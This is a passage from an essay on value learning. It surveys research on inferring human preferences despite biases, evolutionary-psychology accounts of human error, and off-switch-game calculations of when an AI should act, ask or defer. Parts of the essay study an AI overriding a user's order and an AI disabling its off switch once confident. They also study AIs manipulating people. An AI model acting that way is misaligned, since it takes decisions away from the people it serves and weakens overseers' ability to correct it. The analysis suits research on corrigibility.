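Now suppose an observer doesn't know what Beth prefers. The observer starts out thinking that either preference is equally likely, then watches her for three days. On the first two, every road to the café passes the doughnut shop, and she eats doughnuts. On the third, a longer road that avoids the shop is open, and she takes it and eats at the café.

The observer updates that view by Bayes' rule, comparing how probable the three meals would be under each preference. Under the random-noise model, suppose Beth eats what she prefers on 80% of days. Under the present-bias model, suppose a person who prefers the café gives in at the door 70% of the time and takes the detour, when there is one, 60% of the time. Suppose a person who prefers doughnuts goes in 90% of the time and takes the detour 10% of the time.

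| Assumption | If she prefers the café | If she prefers doughnuts | Probability that she prefers the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 | 0.032 / 0.160 = 20% |
| Present bias | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.294 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 | 0.294 / 0.375 = 78% |

The meals are the same in both rows, but the observer infers opposite preferences. Once the observer allows for present bias, eating the doughnuts is only weak evidence of preferring them, because the person would probably have eaten them either way. The detour is strong evidence against that preference, since someone who prefers doughnuts has little reason to take it.

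The strength of the bias matters too. If a person who prefers the café gave in only 30% of the time, the first figure in the second row would fall to 0.054, and the observer would again think Beth probably prefers doughnuts.

Evans and colleagues inferred the strength from behaviour instead of fixing it in advance. Their program compares many combinations of preferences, beliefs, noise and bias, and gives more weight to those that make the observed behaviour more probable. After a similar set of three meals, it assigned a 59% probability to the person preferring the café. A version without present bias inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the detour only as noise. The program can also account for false beliefs. For example, if a noodle shop on the longer road is closed, Beth may have gone that way expecting it to be open, then settled for the café.

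The program defines Beth's preference as whatever she would choose if delays made no difference, which is a normative assumption. Someone who thinks an immediate pleasure deserves its extra weight could accept every number in the table and still deny that she made a mistake. Likewise, a model of this kind would treat the woman's January plan for her pension, rather than her June order, as her preference, but only because its designers had decided that her June excitement should not count.

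### Comparing the model with human judges

Evans and colleagues asked human judges what a fictional person preferred, since there was no way to look it up. Of 50 people who saw the three meals, 54% thought the person preferred the café. The reported margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be half. Still, if people had simply counted meals, nearly all of them would have said doughnuts.

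Two other experiments asked people to explain a single trip. In the first, 120 people who had already seen the person go to the café twice gave their highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In the second, people saw no earlier trips and wrote their own explanations, 31 for the trip that ended in doughnuts and 40 for the detour. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The program and the people agreed on the three most plausible explanations for each trip.

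The program therefore interprets behaviour somewhat as people do, at least in a simple story about lunch. It could still make the same mistakes they do, and Evans and colleagues say later work should prioritise finding a better standard than human judgement.

### Learning the bias as well

Evans and colleagues chose which biases their program should consider. A program that considers the wrong ones can badly misjudge what people want. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues give an example in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but loses sleep over it and still finishes late because she underestimated the work. A program that considered only present bias might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

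Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data instead. They used a neural network as the planner. To get around the impossibility result, they assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, and then added one of two further assumptions:

- The program already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. The network learns her mistakes from those, then works backwards from her behaviour in the other tasks to find out what she wants there.
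- The person is close to rational. The network first learns to imitate a perfect planner, and the program then adjusts the planner and the inferred values together.

The experiments tested both versions on 12 kinds of simulated person moving around small mazes. Some were rational, and others had present bias, looked only a few steps ahead, or were too confident or not confident enough. Half of the 12 kinds also acted with random noise. The score was the share of the possible reward someone would get by acting perfectly on the values the program had inferred.

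| Method | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume that the person is perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, with some values known | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner, starting from a rational one | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner with neither further assumption | 2.6% |

Learning the bias helped, but only with one of the two further assumptions. The version with neither assumption was better at predicting behaviour. In new mazes it correctly predicted 72% of the rational person's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started from a rational planner, but the values it inferred were almost worthless. This was an example, in ordinary software, of a failure that Armstrong and Mindermann had proved possible.

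The neural network also planned less accurately than an exact planner. When the simulated person was rational, the exact planner recovered 98% of the possible reward, while the network trained on known values recovered 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. But the same exact planner recovered only 9% when the simulated person was noisy, so exact planning helped only when the planner's assumptions about the person were roughly right.

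An assistant could use the version with known values to learn what mistakes the woman who wants to invest her pension tends to make. When she asks for the cheapest train to Leeds, it knows what she wants, so if she keeps overlooking the booking fee, it learns something about her mistakes. But she may not make the same mistakes when investing £200,000. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, but their simulated people had the same biases in every task.

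### How much damage a small modelling error can do

No model of a person will be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct one infers nearly correct values. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that however closely a model matches a person's real behaviour, some possible person fits the data but has values very different from those the model infers. The proof applies when people choose from a continuous range, such as what fraction of a pension to invest.

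In a version of their example, an assistant watches the woman choose a fraction and infers how much she likes risk, on a scale from 0 to 1. It assumes she is noisily rational, which describes her almost perfectly. But if she is very cautious, she also has an absurd attraction to fractions between 97.310% and 97.311%. She picks 97.3105%, and the assistant concludes that she loves risk when she is in fact very cautious.

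The band is so narrow that the assistant's model of her is barely wrong, and she would almost never choose a fraction inside it. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial, because the person behaves oddly in exactly the choices the observer happened to see, and they think it unlikely in practice.

They also proved a more hopeful result, which needs two conditions. The data must point to a single best set of values, so the ambiguity between values and mistakes must already be gone. The person's behaviour and the model of it must also be "strongly log-concave". Roughly, if a value keeps rising, an action that has become less attractive must not become attractive again. Then

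E[‖θ̃ − θ\*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × E[D(π\*, π̃)]

Here θ\* stands for the person's true values and θ̃ for the inferred ones. D measures how far the model's predicted choices π̃ are from her real choices π\*, averaged over the situations she meets. c measures how strongly the second condition holds. Halving D halves the upper bound on the squared error in the inferred values.

The second condition can fail in ordinary cases. An order to hold cash might come from a very timid investor or from a very bold one waiting for a crash, but not from anyone in between. Hong and colleagues give a similar counterexample in a three-by-three maze.

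The guarantee can also be too loose to help, especially for people who plan far ahead, as in saving for retirement. Suppose a person chooses between two actions at each step, with scores from −1 to 1, and values a reward 3% less for each step she has to wait, while the model assumes 2%. The formula for this kind of mistake only limits D to about 67, which guarantees nothing useful about her values.

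In experiments by Hong and colleagues, the errors stayed small. Ten people played a video game in which they had to land a spacecraft, and they tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. The researchers began with a model of a near-perfect pilot and moved it step by step towards one that imitated these people. As the model improved, so did the estimate of what the players were trying to do. But the only thing to infer was the position of the landing pad, a single number that the experimenters knew.

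### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which wrong assumptions would still give the right answer with unlimited data. They counted an answer as right if the same behaviour is best under both the inferred values and the true ones. A stricter test also requires both sets of values to rank all other ways of behaving in the same order.

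If an observer assumes perfect rationality, any mistake about the person risks a wrong answer. An observer who assumes noisy rationality has more room for error. By the first test, the person's errors can follow any pattern, as long as she is most likely to take the best action in every situation. By the stricter test, the observer can be wrong only about how noisy she is.

Alice fails even the first test, because at the shop door she is most likely to do what is worse by her own values. So noisy rationality works as a model of someone who occasionally misses the best option, but not of someone who usually gives in to a particular temptation.

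Under either assumption, the answer can't be guaranteed to match exactly if there is a mistake about how heavily the person discounts the future or about what her actions lead to. Skalse and Abate were surprised that the discount rate had to be exactly right, because researchers often pick it fairly arbitrarily. They expected a slightly wrong rate to do only slight harm, but left that question for later work.

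In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measured how wrong the inferred values are instead of asking only whether they are right. They concluded that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors". They also criticised Hong and colleagues for comparing two sets of values by the difference between their numbers. If one set gives shares 0.01 and funds −0.01, and the other reverses them, the numbers are close, but an assistant that acts on the wrong set buys the wrong thing every time.

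That criticism seems right, and it weakens the hopeful result, because the assistant could still choose badly for her even if the inferred numbers are close to the true ones. The bleak result, however, only describes what can happen. An experiment in which ten people landed a toy spacecraft cannot show how often it happens to real people.

### When a known bias makes values easier to infer

So far bias has only been an obstacle. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, reports that it can also help. They began with a standard formula for planning:

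V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The value V of a situation s is the value of the best action a available in it. To value an action, the planner takes each situation s′ that might follow, adds the immediate reward r to the value of s′ reduced by the discount factor γ, and averages the results, weighted by their probabilities P. Changing one part of the formula at a time gives a different kind of irrational planner. Distorted probabilities make her too optimistic, distorted rewards can make her fear losses too much, and a low γ makes her short-sighted.

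When a program correctly modelled these simulated people, all but one of the biases could make their values easier to infer than a rational person's. For example, suppose the observer knows that k is 1 and that a doughnut is worth 6 to Alice. If she were perfectly rational and went to the café, the observer would learn only that the meal was worth more than 6 to her. Because she is biased, the observer learns from her setting out for the café that the meal is worth more than 8.4, and from her giving in that it is worth less than 18.

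Chan and colleagues found the same thing with a simulated driver that could have any of four sets of preferences. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, it merged into traffic in much the same way whatever it preferred, so the program inferring its preferences learned almost nothing. When it planned only three steps ahead and cared a great deal about speed, it drove off the road to overtake. The short-sighted driver's behaviour removed about half the program's uncertainty about which preferences the driver had.

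The benefit disappears if the program doesn't model the bias. When it treated biased people as noisy, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its starting guess. It often did better than under the noise assumption when it modelled the right kind of bias at the wrong strength, and it did better even with the wrong form of short-sightedness. This makes the practical outlook less bleak than Skalse and Abate's theorems suggest, though only for simulated people. Chan and colleagues used simulations because nobody has an independent record of a real person's values to check the program's guesses against.

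### What recent work has improved

Work from 2015 to 2022 mostly dealt with fixed biases from a short list. Newer work models people whose errors depend on what they have forgotten, noticed or not yet learned. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) describes a person who acts sensibly on beliefs distorted by poor memory. Its method uses her actions to estimate her memory limit and current beliefs as she navigates. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) takes a similar approach to attention, and infers biases from simulated behaviour in traffic scenes recorded on real roads.

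*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies someone who is still learning how to get what she wants. Her early choices are poor guides to her values, but her choices improve with practice. The paper proves that some methods can recover her values under certain assumptions about how she learns, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

These methods could help an assistant treat the woman's mistakes as temporary. If she read about the risks in January and has forgotten them by June, the assistant should not infer that she has stopped caring about security. But the methods rely on data about people's actions, and most of an assistant's information comes from what people say.

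Language models seem well suited to filling that gap, since they can read her explanation and suggest biases that no designer listed. But the evidence so far is discouraging. The models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested usually missed the value behind a choice, and those that Liu and colleagues tested assumed that people are more rational than they are, as the observer did with Beth. A language model could instead just propose explanations, and a calculation like the one Evans and colleagues used could estimate how probable each one is.

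### Fitting known biases and predicting new ones

An observer who has estimated Alice's k can predict that she will probably give in to cakes as well as doughnuts, and perhaps put off going to the dentist. But her k gives no reason to expect her to misread a form or believe in a guarantee that doesn't exist. The observer would have to notice each of those errors and then add a new term to the model. Shah and colleagues' network doesn't need anyone to list the errors, but it too learns only those that appear in its data.

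A theory of human error would predict some errors that no one had seen yet. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* argues that cognitive science has begun to offer such theories by working out what people with limited time, memory and attention would do. According to one of them, people plan with a simplified picture of their situation and attend to whatever seems most useful for the plan.

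That would explain why the woman who planned badly left out next year's rent when she thought about the purchase. The theory also suggests what else she might leave out, such as a fee for early withdrawal on the last page of the terms. The assistant could point out the fee before she had ever made that mistake and see whether she changed her mind.

Even with a theory of limited attention, the assistant still has to decide whether a person's choice reflects her values or a mistake. She may have ignored a fee because she did not notice it, or because she did not care about it. The theory also does not cover every error that a person might later disown. She can remember everything, read every page and still want to beat her brother, and the theory gives no reason to call that a mistake.

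## Predicting errors in unfamiliar conditions from human evolution

Suppose the woman with the pension wants to spend all of it on a lifelong subscription to an AI that talks and jokes like her dead mother. An assistant that has learned from past mistakes has evidence of how people tend to feel after betting everything on one share, but none of how they feel after 20 years of talking to an imitation of their mother, because nobody has done it. The woman's own past corrections are little help, since they were about shares and train tickets.

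Advanced AI will probably create many such conditions, perhaps faster than people can find out which ones they regret. Dearnaley hoped that a theory based on human evolution could predict human errors in these conditions.

### Human judgement in unfamiliar conditions

Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on. They also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool them, such as a photograph that people still recognise as a cat but a program labels a lorry. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argued that human values probably have the same weaknesses. People formed their judgement in a limited range of situations, and he saw no reason to expect it to work well outside that range.

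Dai worried that even AIs that sincerely try to help might give people new powers too quickly for their moral thinking to keep up. They might also offer pleasures that some part of the mind cannot resist, as video games already do for some players. An AI that searched for whatever a person likes most could in effect be searching for an adversarial example. It might also produce a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

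Other AIs might manipulate people on purpose. Dai thought manipulating people would be easier than protecting them from manipulation, because a manipulator can easily check whether its target has adopted the values it wants to instil. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify the difference.

One alignment researcher replied that the analogy is weaker than it looks, because people can reason explicitly and notice when they don't understand a situation, which has served them well in places very unlike the ones they evolved in. Dai accepted that gut feeling and reasoning can check each other, but pointed out that both can be wrong in the same direction, and that cults have exploited this without AI. Another commenter trusted gut feelings more than reflection, since a grand theory may seem to justify killing a whole class of people even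 when its followers instinctively feel that this is wrong.

Another objection, similar to Enoch's, was that a person's values cannot be wrong if they define what is right for her. Dai's worry therefore requires a standard of correctness, such as whether the woman would reject her choice if she had better information.

Dai argues from analogy, not measurement. The argument gives an assistant reason to be suspicious of judgements made in unfamiliar conditions, including those of the people who correct the assistant, but no way to tell which judgements are wrong.

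### From evolved dispositions to predicted errors

In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Dearnaley starts from the claim that evolution shaped animals' behaviour as much as their bodies. He defines human values as people's evolved dispositions about outcomes, including a liking for flowers, seashores, temperatures around 75°F, honesty and a limited kind of freedom. Some values, such as the wish to have all the money in every bank vault in town, serve a person and her relatives. Others, such as the sense that the money belongs to somebody else, are compromises that let unrelated people live together.

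The definition covers what nearly everybody shares. Dearnaley leaves open what to do if 2–4% of people turn out to have different genes for some value.

These dispositions rank some outcomes and leave others unranked, which mathematicians call a partial ordering. Write x ≻ y when shared human dispositions favour x over y. A utility function U, which gives every outcome a number, is compatible with them if

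U(x) > U(y) whenever x ≻ y

Suppose the pension could lead to security (S), the gamble on the shares (G) or certain ruin (R). Nearly everyone's dispositions favour S and G over R, but suppose they do not settle whether S is better than G. Then scores of 2, 1 and 0 for S, G and R and scores of 1, 2 and 0 are both compatible with human values. An AI that prefers security and an AI that prefers the gamble could both count as aligned, and the theory does not treat a taste for risk as an error.

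The predictions of error come from evolutionary mismatch, which occurs when an inherited disposition that served people well in ancestral conditions no longer does. Dearnaley thinks human dispositions suit hunter-gatherers in Stone Age Africa fairly well, farmers less well and industrial societies even less, because societies have changed faster than genes. Some dispositions still serve people well, such as avoiding injury, although people now have more to fear from cars than from leopards.

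The assistant can use evolutionary mismatch to predict how a woman might misjudge the imitation mother. Until very recently, anything that talked like her mother was her mother, so a disposition to trust that voice was safe. Now a company can own the voice, and she may still trust it as she would her mother. The assistant could warn her about this without waiting 20 years for complaints from the first customers.

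But Dearnaley also says that on subjects far enough from Stone Age life, such as the geography of Jupiter's moons, evolved intuitions contribute little or nothing. Any intuitions people have about such subjects are extrapolations that evolutionary psychology cannot easily predict. This is a serious limitation, because he wanted a theory of errors partly for unfamiliar conditions. The theory works best for conditions that recognisably resemble ancestral ones, as the imitation mother does.

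### What to do about sugar and fat

Dearnaley's main example of mismatch is the love of sugar and fat, both of which are now cheap. The AIs that he imagines asking about it want to know which of these they should do:

- respect the taste, and let people eat themselves to death
- serve the values people would have if evolution had perfectly adapted them to their present environment
- find some compromise between the two
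- improve the fit between people and their environment, for example with better versions of the appetite-reducing drug Ozempic

He cannot use evolutionary psychology to choose between these, because it predicts best when a species is in equilibrium with its surroundings, and modern humans are not. He looks instead at what societies already do. They let people do as they like when little is at stake, and they nag, print warning labels and shame people as the stakes rise. He adds that most people want this, because they like sugar but don't want to die.

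If most people do want it, much of the case for interfering rests on conflicts among their own aims. Someone who wants cake but wants even more to see her grandchildren grow up is making a mistake by the coherence standard, and a doctor could point that out without mentioning evolution. It is harder to show that someone who knows the risks and still prefers the cake is mistaken, because mismatch explains her craving but does not show that she has weighed it wrongly.

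For serious cases with no easy fix, Dearnaley turns to reflection. He wants the AIs to discuss with people what those people would say under the conditions of coherent extrapolated volition, and also if they "were more evolved". He would extend this only a certain distance, not until the process converges. A reader commented that this seemed to continue Yudkowsky's proposal rather than offer an alternative. Dearnaley largely agreed, saying he considers reflecting on our values, and being willing to change them, an evolved human value.

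In these cases, evolutionary theory suggests which preferences may be errors, but reflection determines whether they are. An AI that used the theory this way would still have to decide whose reflection to count and how much of it.

### Maladaptive does not mean mistaken

The phrase "more evolved" raises a separate problem. In biology, a disposition is adaptive if it tends to increase fitness, roughly a person's success in passing on her genes through her own children and those of her relatives. Contraception generally lowers fitness, but people who use it usually know what it does and get the result they wanted, and few seem to regret using it.

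If evolution had perfectly adapted people to a world with contraception, they would presumably want babies as urgently as people now want sex. An AI that served those people's values would treat a couple's decision to stop at two children as an error. Hardly any couple today would accept this as a correction of their own values.

A comment in the discussion of *Constitutional AI Alignment* (2026), a set of principles that Dearnaley drafted for AI systems, shows the same difficulty. The comment rules out a future in which humanity becomes sterile and something else replaces it, on the grounds that every member of a sterile species has zero fitness. It also calls sterilising people against their will a crime against humanity, for an evolutionary reason it describes as self-evident. But a forced sterilisation can have the same effect on fitness as a vasectomy that a man asked for, and it is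 a crime because the victim did not agree to it.

Armstrong and Mindermann note that human goals are not evolution's goals, and Dearnaley does not want an AI to maximise fitness either. In *Constitutional AI Alignment*, he points out that such an AI might turn people into bacteria, because the same resources would support far more bacteria than people. He wants AI to serve the aims people actually have, so a preference cannot count as mistaken merely because it lowers fitness. Mismatch can at most suggest that a preference may no longer get people what they care about, and somebody has to check this against another standard.

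### Explanations that are easy to invent

Dearnaley concedes that much of evolutionary psychology currently consists of "plausible just-so-hypotheses", which are much easier to propose than to test.

Evolution can explain the wish to beat a brother in more than one way. Perhaps rivalry between brothers helped in a small band of hunters, where the winner got more food and better mates, but misfires when it costs £200,000. Or perhaps wealth still impresses people, so the rivalry works as it did then. The woman's order is consistent with both explanations. An assistant that accepted whichever seemed more plausible could find an evolutionary reason to override almost any order.

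The sugar example is more convincing because doctors can measure the harm. They would know that too much sugar is dangerous even without a theory of why people like it. The evolutionary explanation adds the most where nobody has measured the harm, but it is also hardest to test in those cases.

Dearnaley claims to have a definition of human values and a field in which to study them, but he acknowledges that much work remains and expects that AIs would have to "pretty-much solve" evolutionary psychology to finish it. The resulting theory does not exist yet, so an assistant that has to deal with a pension order this afternoon cannot use it.

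Evolutionary psychology alone also doesn't settle which evolved dispositions to keep. One reader objected that deriving values from it would encourage tribalism. Dearnaley replied that people's tendency to think of their tribe as a small group is now maladaptive, because they live among billions of others, some of whom have nuclear weapons. He may well be right about the danger, but he keeps fairness and extends it to the whole species while treating narrow tribal loyalty as outdated. Evolution alone doesn't give someone who cares more about their tribe than the species a reason to accept that choice.

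### Sympathy for AI systems

Dearnaley's most disputed example of an error is moral concern for AI. He argues that people evolved to give one another moral weight because it helped them cooperate with others who had interests of their own. An AI's makers could in principle build it to care only about human wellbeing. Giving it moral weight would then, in his view, be a category error, like trying to drink from a mirage. He also thinks the error could be fatal, since people who gave rights to a powerful AI that was not fully aligned might lose control of it.

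The distinction depends on whether evolution shaped a mind's motives, not on whether the mind has a biological body, so Dearnaley would give moral weight to a human mind copied into a computer.

One reader of Dearnaley's post answered that a sentient being's suffering matters, "full stop". They would not want to give up this conviction even if it was risky or a category error. They also didn't think it committed them to taking the risk, since someone who cares about a dangerous AI could store it safely until people knew how to look after it. They would support killing a superintelligence to prevent great harm, as they would a human dictator, but would still find it tragic.

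Dearnaley did not object to storing the AI if people could do it safely. He also clarified that he does not reject moral weight for every AI. He is neutral about giving it to systems much less capable than people, and cautiously supports giving it to poorly aligned systems of roughly human ability that behave much as humans do. Above that level of ability, he thinks people should build only well-aligned AIs, which he expects would decline moral weight if offered it.

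The reader seems to have the stronger argument. The danger of giving an AI power is a reason not to give it power, but it doesn't show that concern for the AI's suffering is a mistake, any more than the danger of releasing a murderer shows that his pain doesn't matter. Dearnaley's evolutionary account explains why people have such concern, and the reader still had it after hearing the account. If we judge values by whether people keep them after informed reflection, that is some evidence that this one is not an error.

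An AI that adopted Dearnaley's theory would still have to class this reader as mistaken. It might also class as mistaken anyone whose sympathies went beyond the relationships in which sympathy evolved. If it overrode people on that basis, it would replace a value that some of them hold after careful thought with a view about what that value is for.

### Debunking a value without refuting it

Philosophers have a more careful way to use evolution against a value, called an evolutionary debunking argument. They claim that natural selection shaped the value and that natural selection does not track moral truth. If both claims hold, people have lost their reason to trust the value.

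To explain the reasoning, Dale and Saad imagine someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that she was once given a pill designed to produce that belief. She no longer has a good reason to hold the belief, though it might still be true. Similarly, a successful debunking argument leaves people less certain of a value without showing that the opposite value is correct.

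Such debunking arguments apply only to values that can be true or false. The love of sugar is not a belief about the moral facts, so natural selection cannot have made it mistaken about them. Many debunking arguments also fail if moral facts depend on people's own attitudes, as the rules of etiquette do. But Dale and Saad show that some can still work. Suppose the moral facts are whatever people would settle on after reflecting with full information, and a person believes that wasting food is always wrong. If learning where this belief came from would lead them to drop it, evidence about its origin counts against it.

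Debunking arguments about AI systems can also support the opposite of Dearnaley's conclusion. Dale and Saad imagine that people turn out to be biased against digital minds because of the opportunities for cooperation their ancestors had. This bias would not reflect any real moral inferiority in digital minds, so people might have to stop excluding those minds' preferences. Dearnaley starts from a similar story about cooperation and concludes that people should distrust their sympathy. Evolutionary history could explain both attitudes, so it cannot establish which one is the error.

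An AI that took debunking arguments seriously could also go too far. Dale and Saad describe a system that learns to reject prejudice against other species because the prejudice grew out of tribal instincts. It might then reject people's special concern for their friends and family, which may have grown out of the same instincts. It might also debunk its own training, since the people who shaped its values were often not tracking the truth.

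Dale and Saad therefore think that an AI should err on the side of changing its values too little. Responding wrongly to a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, while responding correctly would not make a dangerous AI safe. One remedy they suggest is a "parliament" of AIs with different philosophical outlooks, which could act only when its members largely agreed. To test it, they propose giving three AIs fabricated evidence that evolution, rather than any moral truth, explains why people think early death is bad. The AIs would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget. The parliament would pass the test if at least one AI voted against the killing. Dale and Saad do not report running the test.

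Their caution supports deference when the only evidence of a mistake is a story about a value's origin. Dearnaley is confident in evolutionary psychology, but his principles for AI systems also favor deference. In *Constitutional AI Alignment*, an AI assumes by default that a human who corrects it is right. It also takes extra care with outcomes far outside familiar conditions, because its predictions of what people value may be wrong there.

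### Biases as good use of limited thought

The theory that people overlook things because their attention is limited belongs to a wider approach called resource rationality, which explains many biases as a good use of limited thought. The best way of thinking, h, is the one that maximises

E[U(h)] − C(h)

where E[U(h)] is how good a result it can be expected to produce and C(h) is what the thinking costs.

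As an example of anchoring, suppose a shopper estimates a product's value by starting from a number she has just seen and adjusting towards the true value. She starts £16 away, and each adjustment halves the error but takes time and effort worth £3 to her.

| Adjustments | Remaining error | Cost of thinking | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £16 | £0 | £16 |
| 1 | £8 | £3 | £11 |
| 2 | £4 | £6 | £10 |
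| 3 | £2 | £9 | £11 |

She does best to stop after two adjustments, although her estimate is still £4 too close to the number she saw. If every pound of error mattered twice as much to her, a third adjustment would be worthwhile and would reduce the bias to £2.

Her estimate is a mistake by the standard of perfect calculation, but by the standard of resource rationality she thought about it for the right amount of time. An AI that can make the third adjustment with very little computation may improve her estimate without treating her as irrational. This kind of error should also shrink when she gets more time or help. If the woman with the pension still wants the shares after the assistant has done all the arithmetic for her, too little thought becomes a less likely explanation.

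The approach shares a weakness with evolutionary psychology. A researcher who is free to assume how much effort thinking takes can make almost any bias look sensible, so the explanation is persuasive only when someone has measured that effort or predicted how the bias would change with it.

Resource rationality predicts a faster kind of mismatch in unfamiliar conditions. People learn shortcuts that work in their usual circumstances, such as trusting a familiar voice, and these can fail when those circumstances change. Unlike an inherited craving, a learned shortcut can change within weeks if its failures are quick and obvious. But the woman who buys the imitation mother will buy it only once, and she may not know for years whether trusting the voice was a mistake.

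## Calculating when to defer

Suppose an assistant has a rough idea of how often the woman with the pension misjudges what she wants. It still has to choose between buying funds against her order, asking her first, and doing as she said. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how to calculate which of these is best for her. The paper is about a robot that someone might want to switch off, but its model fits any case in which an AI can leave a decision to a person.

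### Acting, asking and standing down

In the game, an AI is considering an action that is worth U to a person. She knows U. The AI knows only how likely each value of U is, and it wants to do what is best for her. It has three options:

- act without asking, which is worth U
- ask, and act only if she agrees, which is worth U if she agrees and 0 if she refuses
- stand down, which is worth 0

In the pension case, the action is buying a spread of funds instead of the shares she ordered, and carrying out her order has a value of 0. U is then how much better the funds would be for her, by whichever standard of correctness the designers have chosen. Acting means overriding her, and standing down means obeying her without comment.

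Write π(U) for the probability that she agrees to an action worth U. The value of asking, compared with the better of the other two options, is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

where E is the average over everything the AI considers possible. The AI should ask when Δ is positive.

A rational person in this model agrees if U is at least 0 and refuses otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that asking such a person is never worse than acting or standing down. Asking is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action could be good or bad for her, because her refusals remove only the bad outcomes.

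*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) repeats an example from Stuart Russell, who helped devise the off-switch game. A robot, Rob, can book Alice an expensive hotel, which he thinks is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her. Booking it without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that she will agree, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, Rob is already 90% sure that she would like the hotel, but asking is still slightly better, at 40.5 against 40.

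All of this depends on her answer being related to what is good for her. If lightning sometimes struck the off switch, a robot would learn nothing about its owner's wishes from being switched off that way, and it would do at least as well by following its own best guess.

An AI that is certain of U learns nothing from her answer either. If she is rational, asking does no harm, because she will say what the AI already knows. But if the AI is certain that the funds are worth 10 more to her, and she would wrongly refuse them one time in ten, asking leaves her worse off by 1 on average. An AI in this model therefore has a reason to defer only while it is unsure what she wants and she is reasonably good at choosing it.

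### A worked example

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the funds would be better for the woman by 10, and a 40% chance they would be worse by 10. Overriding her is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If she never errs, asking her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, since she refuses the funds whenever they would be worse.

Now suppose that her answer is wrong at a rate e, whichever option is better for her. Asking is then worth

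0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

which is more than 2 as long as e is below 0.4. She could give the wrong answer more than a third of the time and the assistant should still ask.

The limit changes with the assistant's confidence and with what is at stake:

| Chance that the funds are better | Gain if they are | Loss if they are not | Value of overriding | Value of asking | Ask if e is below |
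|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 6 − 10e | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9.5 − 10e | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 100 | 4.5 | 9.5 − 14.5e | 0.34 |

When the gain and the loss are equal, the limit on her error rate is the assistant's own chance of being wrong. An assistant that is 95% sure should ask her only if she is wrong less than 5% of the time. If a mistaken override would cost her 100, perhaps because the shares would have given her control of a family business, asking is still better even if she is wrong about a third of the time.

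At the limit, a refusal would leave the assistant undecided. Suppose it is 95% sure, the stakes are equal and she errs 30% of the time. If she refuses the funds, the chance that they are better for her falls only to

(0.95 × 0.3) / (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7) = 89%

The assistant would still expect the funds to be better, so it would regret having agreed to abide by her answer.

An assistant can also become more confident without asking. If it read ten years of her messages and its confidence rose from 60% to 95%, the limit would fall from 0.4 to 0.05, and it might stop consulting her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the person's decision is the only source of information about what she wants. With other sources, an AI might have a reason to disable its off switch, learn more and then decide for itself. That would be especially bad if its confidence came from a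 false model of her.

Designers could try to prevent this by making the AI less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the added uncertainty strengthens the AI's incentive to ask but makes it less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. An assistant that took no view on whether the woman wanted safety or growth would have trouble picking a fund to propose to her.

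### Mistaken vetoes and mistaken approvals

The woman may be more likely to make one of two mistakes than the other. She might wrongly veto the assistant's proposal, insisting on the shares out of envy when the funds would suit her better. Or she might wrongly approve it, giving in because the assistant sounds as though it knows best when she really wants the shares.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the value of asking for any pattern of error. It depends on only five numbers. Let p be the chance that the action is good for her, G its average value if it is good, L the average loss if it is bad, v the rate of mistaken vetoes and f the rate of mistaken approvals. Then asking is worth

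p × (1 − v) × G − (1 − p) × f × L

For an assistant that is 60% sure, with 10 at stake either way, asking is worth 6 − 6v − 4f and acting without asking is worth 2. If she makes only mistaken vetoes, asking is worth 6 − 6v, so acting without asking is better only if she vetoes more than two thirds of the proposals that would be good for her. If she makes only mistaken approvals, asking is worth 6 − 4f. This falls to 2 only if she approves everything, so mistaken approvals alone can never justify acting without asking.

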